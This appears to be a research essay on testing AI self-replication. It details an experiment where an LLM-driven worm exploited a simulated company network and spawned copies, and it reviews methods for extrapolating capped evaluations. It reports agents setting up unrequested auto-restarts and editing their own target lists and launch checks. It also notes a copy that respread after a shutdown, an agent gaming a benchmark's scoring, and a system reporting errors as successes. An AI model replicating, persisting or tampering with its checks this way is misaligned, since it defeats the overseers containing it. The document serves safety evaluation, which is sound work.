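The 33 virtual machines imitated a company's servers, workstations and small devices, such as a printer and a camera. Each run started with one agent on one machine outside this group. The agent had no information about the network's layout or the machines' flaws, and nobody helped it after launch. For each machine, it had to find a flaw, gain administrator access and start an independent copy of itself there, which then looked for its own targets. The copies reached an average of 5.1 generations, and two runs reached seven.

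| Stage | Total over 15 runs | Average per run |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on a machine | 954 | 63.6 |
| Agent identified the right flaw | 785 | 52.3 |
| Agent gained full control | 346 | 23.1 |
| Agent started a copy | 306 | 20.4 |

Guan and colleagues report that the agent gained control in 44% of the attempts in which it had already identified the right flaw. Of all 954 attempts, 36% led to full control and 32% to a running copy. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, a newsletter about AI research, puts the overall rate at about 37%. His figure is higher because it uses rates averaged over machines, which gives less weight to the many failed attempts on the hardest machines.

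The paper also reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 machines out of the 31.3 whose flaws the worm identified. Out of all 33 machines, the share is 70%.

Results varied widely between runs. The diagrams of individual runs show 27 compromised machines in the most successful run and 12 in the least successful, which got no further than three generations. An evaluator who did only one seven-day run might have seen either result.

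### What a shorter test would have reported

Guan and colleagues describe the spread as linear at first and slower later. It reached half the network in about five days. A straight line from the start to that point gives a rough estimate of how far it would have spread in shorter tests.

| Length of run | Machines with a copy | Share of the seven-day total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.3 | 1% |
| 6 hours | 0.8 | 4% |
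| 24 hours | 3.3 | 16% |
| 48 hours | 6.6 | 32% |
| 5 days | 16.5 | 81% |
| 7 days (measured) | 20.4 | 100% |

The true early figures may be higher because growth slowed later, or lower because the first agent had to explore the network before it could attack anything. If "half the network" refers to machines under the worm's control, the estimates for copies should be about a tenth lower.

If copies appeared at random at a constant average rate of 0.8 every six hours, about 44% of six-hour runs would have produced no copy. With a two-hour limit, like the one in the Fudan study, the figure would be about 76%. An evaluator with only a few runs could easily have concluded that the worm did not work.

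A 24-hour test would probably have avoided that mistake and shown that the worm could spread, since only about 4% of runs would have ended without a copy. But it would have understated how far the worm spread, because there were only about three copies per run by then, a sixth of the number at the end of the week.

This run also had a time limit, which was seven days. The worm was still adding about two machines a day between the fifth day and the seventh, so a longer run would probably have reached more. However, the remaining machines were the hardest, and growth would have stopped at 33 machines.

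The worm was slow because the agent called the model hundreds of times for each target. Even with many copies working at once, a new one appeared only about every eight hours. In Palisade's chain, where each target had one simple flaw, it took less than an hour. Guan and colleagues point out that the slower pace gives defenders more time than a conventional worm does, but they expect that time to shrink as models and hardware improve. Five days is still half the ten-day median for detecting an intrusion, though this worm did nothing to hide.

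### How the worm spread when most attempts failed

The harness divided each attack into stages, such as exploring a machine or gaining administrator access, and limited the number of steps in each stage. An agent that ran out of steps in a critical stage had to leave the machine and choose another target. Within a stage, an agent that made no progress for several steps had to try a different idea about how the machine was vulnerable. The researchers added these rules because the model otherwise kept trying methods that had already failed.

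These caps ended an attempt, not the whole run. The machine remained a target, and another copy could try it later without the first agent's mistaken assumptions. A cap of this kind can help a run achieve more by stopping hopeless attempts and leaving time for others.

Retries work best when failures are mistakes in execution, as most of these failures were. Among attempts that identified the right flaw but did not gain control, 66% failed because the agent made a mistake in carrying out a suitable attack, such as a syntax error. In another 25%, the agent knew the type of flaw but could not find exactly where it was.

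The results for five machines show how much the retries added. The worm could take over each machine at most once per run, so the last column gives the share of the 15 runs in which it took over that machine.

| Machine | Attempts in all 15 runs | Success per attempt | Success per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Harder | 38 | 29% | 73% |
| Harder still | 44 | 20% | 60% |
| Very hard | 64 | 6% | 27% |
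| Hardest | 54 | 2% | 7% |

(The paper's own rates per attempt are up to about five points higher for these machines, apparently because they leave out some attempts.)

A single attempt usually failed on the machines in the middle of the table, but the worm usually got into them within the week. Retries barely helped on the hardest machines. Six machines took up nearly a third of all attempts, and the worm gained control of them in only 19 of 90 possible cases. The average success rate therefore includes both machines where the agent was unlucky and machines where it lacked the skill.

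Later attempts also had more information. Copies shared the passwords they found, and five of the 33 machines were designed to be entered with a password from another machine. Even a skilled agent might have had no way into these machines in the first hour. A short test can miss this kind of success because the agent has not yet gathered the information it needs.

Information from outside the network also helped. Three machines had flaws made public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The harness could retrieve published descriptions of these flaws, and the worm gained control in 41 of 67 attempts. A copy that lasted for months would keep gaining new ways to attack machines as more flaws were published. This advantage could appear quickly, since attackers had exploited one of the three flaws within ten hours of its disclosure.

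The worm spread at a roughly constant rate at first, even though a growing number of copies were making attempts. One likely reason is that it took over the easy machines early, leaving harder targets for the later attempts. The copies in each run also shared a limited supply of computing power, which may have slowed the spread.

### What the test made easier

Every machine on the network had at least one exploitable flaw and could reach all the others. Nobody was defending the network, and it had no antivirus software, intrusion detection or active firewall. On a company's network, an agent would waste attempts on many well-protected machines before it found a vulnerable one. Alerts from failed attempts could also lead an administrator to isolate the machines the agent had already taken.

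Guan and colleagues also prepared much of the copying in advance. Their agents kept making errors installing software on new machines, so the researchers wrote tools that packaged the worm's code, installed what it needed and launched the copy. With these tools, 88% of the machines under the worm's control received a running copy. The model still had to deal with problems such as missing permissions, but unlike the agents in the Fudan study, it did not have to work out the whole procedure.

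This help is realistic for a worm that a person releases, because that person can supply such tools. The 88% is therefore a fair estimate for that threat, but a poor one for an agent that decides to replicate by itself and has no tools for the purpose.

Some features of the test put the worm at a disadvantage. The worm used a model that was small and old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger models would make fewer of the errors that caused most failures. A set-up error also made one machine impossible to exploit in 10 of the 15 runs.

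The experiment fell furthest short of full self-replication because copies contained the worm's code but not the model's weights, and the model ran outside the network. Five of the 33 machines represented computers with graphics processors, but had none in the main runs. The researchers instead served the model from a shared pool of 30 processors so that they could run 15 experiments at once.

Guan and colleagues designed the worm to have no single point of failure, and they describe it that way. In the main runs, however, each copy sent its requests back through the chain of copies that had created it to the first machine, which forwarded them to the pool. Switching off that machine would have cut off every copy from the model, as switching off the separate server would have in Anthropic's eight-machine test. The seven-day results therefore don't show that the worm would have survived without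 the first machine.

### Copying the model as well

A separate test covered the missing step. The researchers attached graphics processors to the five machines and gave the agent an administrator's login for each, so it did not have to break in. The agent then had to copy the worm, start the model on the new machine and launch a copy that used it. This worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Launching a copy that relied on a model elsewhere worked in 30 of the 32 (93.8%).

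The difference comes mostly from the extra work of running a model server, which needs more software and configuration. Guan and colleagues expect that a better harness would remove much of it.

Together, the two tests give an idea of how well the worm could have supplied its own computing power. In the main runs, it took over an average of 3.7 of the five machines meant to have graphics processors. If 68.8% of those had gone on to run the model, that would have been two or three machines. Each can handle three to six requests at a time, depending on the processor, so together they could have handled between 6 and 18. The shared pool provided about ten per run.

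By the end of the week, the worm might have had roughly as much computing power as the experiment gave it. At the start it would have had less, and would have depended on the computer that launched it until it captured a suitable machine. The researchers accept that this may make their timings too fast. No run combined a week of spread with copies of the model, so the estimate rests on two tests under different conditions.

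### A worm that came back after a shutdown

The main runs did not measure how long each copy lasted, and the researchers left out features that would make the worm harder to remove. Two incidents still provide some evidence about persistence.

In two runs, an agent arranged for its copy to restart automatically if something stopped it, though the instructions didn't include this. In one of these runs, the copy reappeared after its original process had ended. The researchers removed the restart arrangements when they found them.

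The other incident happened in a run that the researchers excluded from their results. They had accidentally packaged administrators' passwords for the test network with the worm's code. The agent found the passwords and shared them with the other copies, and the worm spread very quickly. After 80 hours, the researchers stopped the agents by hand but missed one. That copy still had the passwords and spread through the network again.

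The passwords made this far easier than it would normally be, so the speed of the second wave means little. But the second wave does show a weakness in measuring persistence copy by copy. Defenders who remove 19 of 20 copies have a 95% success rate by that measure, yet the network may soon be full again if the last copy can still reach the other machines and nobody has changed the passwords or repaired the flaws. An evaluator who stopped watching at hour 80 would have recorded a successful clean-up.

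Long tests also give agents more time to interfere with the test. Agents sometimes edited a list in their own code of machines they were not allowed to attack, or removed a check that prevented a copy from starting. Containment held because the researchers had placed the real barriers outside the machines the agents controlled. For the same reason, they inspected the machines directly, rather than relying on the agents' logs, to confirm which ones had been running copies.

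### Software that would take a person weeks

In work unrelated to self-replication, researchers have let agents run for much longer than a week. An older result suggested that the extra time would do little good. On RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of research engineering tasks, agents did better than human experts when both had two hours, but worse when both had a total of 32 hours across several attempts.

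More recent agents have completed far larger pieces of work. In *MirrorCode*, which the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees. The 25 programs range from small utilities to large tools for bioinformatics and cryptography.

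Clark reports that agents rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once, and four more with a score above 99%. Counting a program as solved after one perfect run favours the agents, as pass@k does. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports a score of 56% for the leading model, Claude Opus 4.7, and says that every model failed on the most complex tasks.

One of the programs, a bioinformatics toolkit called gotree, has about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that a software engineer would take 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it without AI. Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251, and its best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. A task that takes a person months may fit into a one-day test if the agent does not have to wait for anyone.

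In a much longer run, on one of the largest programs, an agent worked for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. Epoch AI cites this run to illustrate the size of the budgets and does not report its score, so the run shows that an agent can keep working for 19 days, but not that it used the time well. The run cost about $6 an hour, compared with $18 for the gotree run. The agent may have used a cheaper model or spent more of its time running programs and waiting for the results.

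Even these tests have caps. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. That token cap is 100 times the largest in AISI's study of inference compute. The seven-day limit would have stopped the 19-day run about 12 days early.

Agents in MirrorCode get no human help, but they do get excellent feedback. They can run the original program on any input and compare its output with that of their own version, so they can find most of their errors themselves. Some of the models may also have seen the original programs in training. Epoch AI found no sign that agents had memorised several of the programs they rebuilt, and it found signs of memorisation for some programs they failed to rebuild. This suggests that memorisation was not the main reason for success, though it may still have helped.

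MirrorCode's tasks also differ from those behind METR's time horizons. In *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a discussion of those horizons, a METR member comments that MirrorCode turned out to be less representative of the tasks already in METR's suite. A replicating agent rarely has a perfect example to check each step against.

### Eleven days on a proof

Agents had even better feedback when they wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the company, set out to see how far its Claude model could get. A team of Claude agents finished in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

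The human contribution was small. Peng chose the goal and started the work, and Anthropic describes Claude as working "largely autonomously", so it may have received some guidance along the way. Mathematicians had also proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents were translating and completing a known argument rather than discovering one.

According to Anthropic's project timeline, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the run began on 7 August and the finished proof contains no unproved placeholders. A four-day cap would have been misleading here too. At the average rate, the agents would have proved more than 10,000 theorems by then, but a test that counted only the final proof would have scored them zero.

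Lean is also the reason so much work could fit together. It rejects a faulty step at once, so an agent can correct the step before other work depends on it. A theorem that Lean has accepted remains proved for the rest of the run, but a copy that an AI has made of itself may later stop running.

### Long work without a reliable check

Agents do less well when they get no signal of whether their work is good. Clark describes *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. The agent solved the engineering problems, but the papers' human authors rejected both of its attempts. It settled early on a narrow set of ideas, struggled to drop unpromising ones and did not respond to feedback on how to improve its experiments. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show that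 an agent with a long budget and working code can still fail at the research itself.

The examples differ in both how much people helped and what the agent could check.

| Work | Duration | Human help | Feedback during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (Guan and colleagues) | 7 days | None after launch, but prepared tools for copying | Whether an attack worked and whether a copy started |
| MirrorCode (Epoch AI) | 14 hours to 19 days in the runs described | None | Output of the original program |
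| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 11 days | One researcher started it and the agents worked largely alone | Automatic check of every step |
| Two research papers (described by Clark) | Not given | Authors supplied the question | Comments on the research, but no automatic check of its quality |

The worm had weaker feedback than the coding and mathematics agents, but it could still detect whether it had gained control of a machine. By contrast, an agent keeping copies running for weeks can go long periods without any sign that something is wrong.

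*ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents on this kind of work by replaying weeks of events. In one task, an agent has to deliver a digest every day, and in one version of the test it decides how long to sleep between periods of work. One Claude Haiku agent did this correctly for a week, so a seven-day test would have recorded a perfect result. It then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the remaining digests on the last day.

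Agents in this benchmark often chose a sleep interval at the start and kept it throughout. In one Qwen run, the agent woke only every 12 hours and scored 5.5, while runs in which the agent woke every six hours scored 38. An agent looking after copies of itself also has to choose how often to wake, because waking less often saves tokens but leaves faults unrepaired for longer.

A similar weakness appears in *ASIWorld* (2026), which places agents in a simulated world where they have to survive. Most agents eventually recovered from errors the software reported, often after much trial and error. They had more trouble preparing for later stages without an error message to prompt them, and they tended to forget small final steps after long periods of repetitive work. Renewing a login before it expires also requires acting without a prompt, and by the time an error message appears, the agent may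 have lost access.

Errors can also stay hidden in systems that people use every day. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites an eight-week study by Wu of a system of agents that ran continuously. Some failures went unnoticed because the model described an error as a plausible success. Checks kept old faults from returning but could not predict new ones. In a replication test, an agent that wrongly recorded a dead copy as healthy would have no reason to replace it.

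There is still little evidence on work of this length. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of what agents can do, finds much stronger public evidence that they can finish a bounded task than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months. It recommends reporting each kind of persistence separately. For a replicated agent, this would mean recording whether the copy is still running, whether it can resume interrupted work and whether its logins remain valid. Guan and colleagues confirmed that copies had started, but did not follow them for long enough to answer these questions.

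## Can a capped result be extended to a longer run?

Following copies for weeks is expensive, so evaluators would like to predict long runs from short ones. AISI lists this as an open question and is developing methods for it. The existing methods differ in what they assume about the time after the cap. In the most successful checks of these methods, the predictions reached less than twice as far as the data they were based on, whereas a four-day run is 24 times as long as a four-hour one.

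### Continuing the success curve

The simplest method is to plot the success rate against the logarithm of the tokens used and extend the line. If the success rate is 60% at the cap and has been rising by 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, the line reaches 70% at ten times the cap. An agent that uses tokens at a steady rate uses 24 times as many in four days as in four hours. That is about 1.4 tenfold increases, so the line reaches 74%.

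Extending a capped result to a longer run works only if nothing new blocks progress after the cap. A replication test might stop while agents are still breaking into machines, a step where extra tokens help a lot. The next step might depend on a cloud provider's decision about an account, where extra tokens help little. The extrapolated success rate would then keep rising while the actual rate stayed flat.

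The rate of improvement can also change within a single kind of task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that gains in the joint government tests of hacking ability slowed markedly after about 150,000 tokens. An evaluator who extrapolated from the earlier, steeper part of the curve would have predicted clear gains at higher budgets, but Model E did not show them.

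A model that is still improving at the cap may level off soon afterwards. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still improving at the cap by the measure McFadyen and colleagues used, but the researchers thought from the shape of the curves that both would soon level off. The shape of the curve can also differ from one model to the next. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving.

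*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company ByteDance, provides detailed evidence on the shape of such curves. Five models worked on 134 tasks, including software engineering, scientific research and mathematical proofs, with three 12-hour runs per task. The average of the best scores so far, on a scale from 0 to 100, closely followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β).

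t is the time since the start, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time when the curve reaches half the ceiling, and β sets its steepness. The proposed explanation is that each solved part of a task makes related parts easier to solve. If x is the share of the attainable score that an agent has reached, the agent's progress per unit of logarithmic time is proportional to x(1 − x). Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to solve.

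To test the S-curve, the researchers fitted it to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest. The typical error was below one point for every model. Over the full runs, the typical error was 0.39 points for the S-curve and 0.72 for a straight line, although the S-curve had one more adjustable number.

The table gives a further comparison based on each model's published average scores. The line runs through the scores at two and eight hours, and the S-curve runs through the scores at two, four and eight hours.

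| Model | Line at 12 hours | S-curve at 12 hours | Measured at 12 hours | Line at 4 days | S-curve at 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 69 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 63 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 40.1 | 39.3 | 53 | 48 |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.4 | 51 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.8 | 31.1 | 31.0 | 42 | 34 |

Both methods come within two points of the measured scores at 12 hours, but their predictions for Opus 4.8 at four days are 15 points apart. A method that fits well up to the cap can therefore still be badly wrong beyond it.

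The S-curve is the more plausible of the two, because it also fitted runs of up to 72 hours on 18 of the tasks. But the researchers fitted that curve to the whole 72 hours, so the fit doesn't show that the first few hours would have predicted the rest. They also expect the S-curve to fail on tasks with strong bottlenecks. Replication has several. For example, an agent can't start a copy without a suitable machine.

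A curve can also rise because the agent has found a flaw in the scoring. While developing the benchmark, ByteDance found an agent that made more than 400 submissions on a fluid dynamics task and worked out the hidden answers from the errors it was shown. It scored a perfect 1.000, compared with 0.165 for the best submission that modelled the physics. ByteDance revised or removed the tasks where it found such problems, but a longer run gives an agent more time to find others.

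Another approach estimates the tokens needed from the length of the task. AISI finds that the number of tokens is roughly proportional to the time the task would take a person, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task 24 times as long would therefore need about 9 to 24 times as many tokens. This estimate is probably too low for the hardest tasks, because AISI based it on the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each task, and so left out tasks that no agent solved.

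### Why single runs are harder to predict than averages

The *EdgeBench* curves are smooth because they average many tasks. On a single task, scores often stay flat for hours and then jump. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational wave. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours, so a four-hour cap would have ended the run before it.

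A replication test usually consists of one task or a handful, so it is closer to a single run than to an average over many. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether anyone can predict the rest of a single run. The forecasters, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, saw results from the first 5% to 20% of the budget on 47 tasks (46 for Opus 5). None predicted better than simply assuming the score would stay where it was. The language models tended to predict gains when the score had stopped improving and then stayed flat.

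This result matters more for replication than ByteDance's successful forecast, because four hours is only 4% of four days.

Seeing more runs of the same task makes it easier to predict which tasks agents will still improve on most. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked tasks by how much agents would still improve, after seeing only the early part of each run. Its ranking scored 0.42 with two runs per task and 0.63 with eight, where higher is better. An evaluator could use such a ranking to choose which tests to run for longer, but it does not give the success rate of the longer test.

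### Repeated attempts

A different method treats a long run as k short, independent attempts and predicts pass@k. If an agent has a chance p of success on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a set of tasks, the average also depends on how much p varies between them. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyses the case where the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of tasks still unsolved after many attempts is then roughly

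C × k^(−α),

where C is a constant and α depends on how many tasks have a chance close to zero. The more such tasks there are, the smaller α is and the less each further attempt helps. Suppose that α is 0.5 and that 10% of tasks remain unsolved after 100 attempts. Reducing this to 1% would take 10,000 attempts. If every task had the same chance of success, 200 attempts would be enough.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this idea to make forecasts. It fits a beta distribution to the results of a limited number of attempts, then calculates the average pass@k for a much larger number.

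The weak point is the choice of distribution. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that results from n attempts per task do not determine pass@k for more than n attempts, however many tasks the test includes. For example, suppose an agent attempts each of 1,000 tasks once and succeeds on 10% of them. Its pass@10 would be 65% if it had a 10% chance on every task, but only 10% if it always solved a tenth of the tasks and never solved the rest. A fitted curve would give a single answer, even though the data fit both cases equally well.

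More attempts per task reduce the uncertainty but do not remove it. If an agent fails a task ten times, the task may be impossible for it, or it may have a 1% chance of success per attempt. Over 100 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be zero in the first case and 63% in the second. RepliBench's ten attempts per task are therefore a poor basis for predicting what an agent could do with a hundred.

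Pass@k describes an agent that starts afresh on each attempt, so even a perfect forecast of it can differ from the agent's score in one long run. ByteDance gave Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of the six shorter runs scored 36.1. In this case, a forecast based on restarts would have been about seven points too low.

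Estimates based on restarts can also be too optimistic outside a laboratory, because nobody resets the target between attempts. Guan and colleagues list a type of failure in which the worm used the right attack but the target's software had stopped responding, probably because of an earlier attempt. An administrator might also notice the first attempt and repair the flaw before the second.

### Multiplying the success rates of milestones

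Some tasks are so hard that complete successes are too rare to count. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a method that Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024 for estimating the success rate on such tasks. The evaluator divides the task into ordered milestones, prepares the situation an agent would face at the start of each, and runs the agent a few times from there. Multiplying the milestones' success rates gives an estimate for the whole task. An agent that passes each of four milestones 20% of the time would complete the task in 0.16% of runs, or one in 625. The evaluator can estimate this from a few dozen short runs, whereas estimating it from complete runs might take thousands.

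The method assumes that the agent must pass every milestone in the planned order and gets one try at each. Højmark and colleagues tested it in 2024 and found that it often underestimates the true success rate. An agent may find a route that skips a milestone, such as downloading published weights instead of extracting guarded ones. The multiplication also leaves out retries, which matter more in longer runs.

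*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* shows that the value of retries depends on what an agent keeps after a failure. Let p be the chance of passing each of k milestones and B the total number of attempts at them. When p is small and B is much larger than k, the chance of completing the task is roughly

- B × p^k if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning;
- (Bp)^k / k! if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

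For larger values of p, an exact calculation is safer. With the same milestone results and 20 attempts, the agent in the example would complete its four milestones 2% of the time if every failure sent it back to the start, and 59% of the time if it kept its progress. Replication is somewhere between these two cases. A copied file stays on the new machine after a failed installation, but the agent loses both the file and the machine if the owner shuts the machine down.

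The prepared starting points can also make the estimate too high, because they leave out problems the agent would have created for itself earlier in the run. The worm experiment provides a small check. The worm started an ordinary copy in 30 of 32 attempts (93.8%) when Guan and colleagues supplied an administrator's login, and on 88% of the machines it had taken over by itself. The difference is in the expected direction, but two failures are too few to measure it, and the full runs included many other machines.

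### Treating unfinished runs as censored

Survival analysis, the statistical study of the time until an event, uses unfinished runs directly. Jiang and colleagues apply it to single answers, treating correct and incorrect answers as two competing ways for a response to end. For agents, the equivalent outcomes are succeeding and giving up.

In the ten-run replication example, suppose the three successes came after one, two and three hours, and two agents gave up after two and three hours. Including the five unfinished runs of four hours each, the agents worked for 31 hours in total. The success rate is then 3/31, or about 0.10 per hour of work, and the rate of giving up is 2/31, or about 0.06 per hour.

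If both rates stay constant, nearly all five remaining runs will end within four days, three of them successfully. The four-day success rate would then be 60%, the same as if an evaluator had dropped the unfinished runs, because both methods assume those runs would succeed at the same rate as the finished ones.

That assumption fails if agents still running near the cap differ from those that finished early, for example because they are stuck. The evaluator cannot tell whether this is so from data collected before the cap, so the four-day rate could still be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Standard methods that assume nothing about the shape of the curve therefore give no estimate beyond the longest observed run. To get one, the evaluator needs either an assumption about later rates or a few longer runs.

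Sonthalia and colleagues repeated 21 capped runs without the cut-off, which provides one check on whether capped results hold for longer runs. In 48 of their original 60 runs, the cheap system the agent built performed worse than the model answering each item directly. Replacing the capped runs with the repeated ones lowered that number only to 47, so almost none of the unfinished runs had been about to match the model.

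*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses censored runs to set an upper bound on how many steps an agent will need, and updates the bound as new results arrive. But if a run reaches a cap below that bound without succeeding, the evaluator cannot tell whether the bound was right. Similarly, an evaluator who stops every run at four hours cannot check any prediction about day two.

AISI also allows for censoring when it estimates time horizons, but the results still depend on the cap. One recent model's 80% horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. The lower figure is fair for the smaller budget, but it underestimates what the model can do with the larger one.

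### Prediction from a model's other abilities

Two models with the same score at the cap may improve at different rates afterwards. On mathematical proofs in *EdgeBench*, for example, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores that later diverged. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict such differences from the models' results on other benchmarks.

They collected scores on 29 benchmarks and reduced them to five numbers per model. They then fitted curves to ten models' early results on 71 tasks in ten categories, from *EdgeBench* and a similar benchmark called AutoLab. In each category, one weighted combination of a model's five numbers set its starting level and another set its growth. The curve describes the odds of the score, which are q/(1 − q) for a score of q between 0 and 1:

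odds at time t = starting odds × (t/t₀)^κ.

Here t₀ is the time of the first measurement and κ is the model's growth rate in that category. Doubling the time multiplies the odds by 2^κ. If κ is 0.5, doubling the time would raise a score of 60% to about 68%, and a score of 90% to about 93%.

The researchers used results from the first 8 of 12 hours on *EdgeBench*, and from the first 60% of the budget on AutoLab, to predict later results. The table gives the typical prediction error, in points out of 100, for the average of all ten categories and for four individual categories.

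| Category | Assuming no change | Each model's own curve | With results on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 3.10 | 2.52 | 2.31 |
| Model development | 6.19 | 3.46 | 3.79 |
| Mathematical proofs | 4.40 | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| System optimisation | 1.71 | 3.97 | 3.46 |
| Systems and software engineering | 1.19 | 1.90 | 1.86 |

Overall, the other benchmarks improved the predictions by about 0.2 points compared with each model's own curve. This small gain is uncertain because Zheng and colleagues chose to use five numbers partly because that worked well on the later results. When they chose using only the early results, the error was between 2.43 and 2.49, barely better than 2.52.

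In the last two categories, assuming no further change worked better. Of the ten categories, these two are probably the closest to setting up a copy on a new machine, since agents in both have to get complex software working. But they are only a rough guide to replication, because the agents didn't have to find machines or keep anything running.

The method predicts results for runs only 1.5 to 1.7 times as long as those in its data, which would extend a four-hour test to about seven hours. It also needs early results from the model being tested, so it cannot replace the capped test. An evaluator would have to give several models the same replication test before fitting the curves.

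In the same study, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 between the first and last intervals, but the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% to 48%, so later gains came from fewer runs. An evaluator who applied the average growth to one unfinished replication run would often predict progress that would not occur.

The researchers had more success deciding when to stop a run. Their rule combines the expected growth for the model with the run's recent progress, and continues the run only if the likely gain justifies continuing. On recorded AutoLab runs, it saved about a third of the time and lost 2.4% of the final score. For replication tests, evaluators could use a similar rule to use a fixed budget on a few long runs with good prospects. But a rule that maximises the average score could stop the rare run that would have succeeded on the third day, and such runs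 are the most important ones to catch in a safety test.

### Retries in the worm experiment

The seven-day worm runs provide a check on the assumption that attempts are independent. When the worm had identified the right flaw, it gained control of the machine 44% of the time, and it started a copy on 88% of the machines it controlled. Multiplying these gives a 39% chance of starting a copy per attempt, or a 91% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. Yet after seven days, copies had reached only 62% of the machines.

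This comparison unfairly makes retries seem much less useful than they would be if attempts were independent. The 39% success rate leaves out attempts in which the worm never found the flaw, and including them lowers it to 32%. The worm also made only about two attempts per machine in each run. Two independent attempts at 32% would succeed at least once 54% of the time, and the worm did slightly better than that.

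Results for individual machines are a better test. They add up to 996 attempts, slightly more than the 954 in the paper's overall totals, and the worm gained control in 337 of them (34%). If all machines had been equally difficult, the worm would have succeeded in about 18 of its 54 attempts on the hardest one, but it succeeded in one.

| Machines | Attempts | Success per attempt | Attempts per machine in each run | Success per run |
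|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 11 | 206 | 75% | 1.2 | 93% |
| Middle 11 | 294 | 40% | 1.9 | 75% |
| Hardest 11 | 496 | 13% | 3.0 | 40% |

(The last two columns leave out ten runs in which a set-up error made one machine impossible to exploit.)

These differences change the forecast for a longer run. The next table gives the expected share of machines under the worm's control if it was allowed the same number of attempts on each machine and stopped once it succeeded. One column uses the overall success rate of 34% for every machine, and the other uses each machine's own rate.

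| Attempts per machine | Same rate for every machine | Each machine's own rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 45% |
| 5 | 87% | 80% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% |

The overall rate is too low for a first attempt, because hard machines took up more of the attempts and so count more in the average. It is too high for a long run, because the machines that remain are mostly hard ones. Under the overall rate, less than one machine out of 33 would remain after ten attempts each, compared with about four under the separate rates.

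Both columns assume that a machine's success rate stays the same from one attempt to the next. In the experiment, shared passwords could raise the rate and damage from failed attacks could lower it. The separate rates are also rough, because two of them are based on a single success.

The number of attempts is also hard to predict. A week allowed only about two attempts per machine, even with many copies running. A forecast of pass@100 is of little use for predicting the result of a four-day run if the agent has time for only three attempts.

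### Copying rate and lifetime

All of these methods predict whether an agent will make a copy. Whether copies go on to spread also depends on how long each one lasts. Let R be the average number of copies that each copy makes before it is lost. If copies are made at a steady rate, then

R = copying rate × mean lifetime.

A copy that makes 0.5 new copies per day and lasts three days has an R of 1.5. The number of copies tends to grow if R is above 1, and the copies will eventually die out if R is below 1.

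The worm runs give a rough estimate of the copying rate. The earlier estimates were 3.3 copies after one day and 16.5 after five, and the measured figure after seven days was 20.4. Each rate in the table is the number of new copies divided by the number of agents at work, including the original. The last column assumes a mean lifetime of 5.5 days, based on how quickly Mirai infections were removed from quarantined homes and assuming a constant removal rate.

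| Period | New copies per agent per day | Lifetime needed for R = 1 | R at a lifetime of 5.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 1.2 | 19 hours | 6.9 |
| Whole week | 0.24 | 4 days | 1.3 |
| Last two days | 0.10 | 10 days | 0.6 |

A one-day test would have suggested explosive growth, but by the end of the week each agent was copying itself less than a tenth as often, partly because few easily compromised machines were left. A larger network would delay this slowdown, although most of its machines might be well protected.

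The worm experiment did not measure how long copies last, which is a much bigger gap in the evidence. The 5.5-day figure comes from a different kind of malware on household devices, and a company's security team might find a copy in an hour or miss it for months. At the week's average copying rate, R is 0.01 if copies last one hour and 7 if they last 30 days.

Running the same test for longer would not solve this problem, because without a defender even a month-long run shows only how often copies fail by themselves. An evaluator would need to include people or software that look for the copies and remove them, as a real organisation would.

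### When a line of copies dies out

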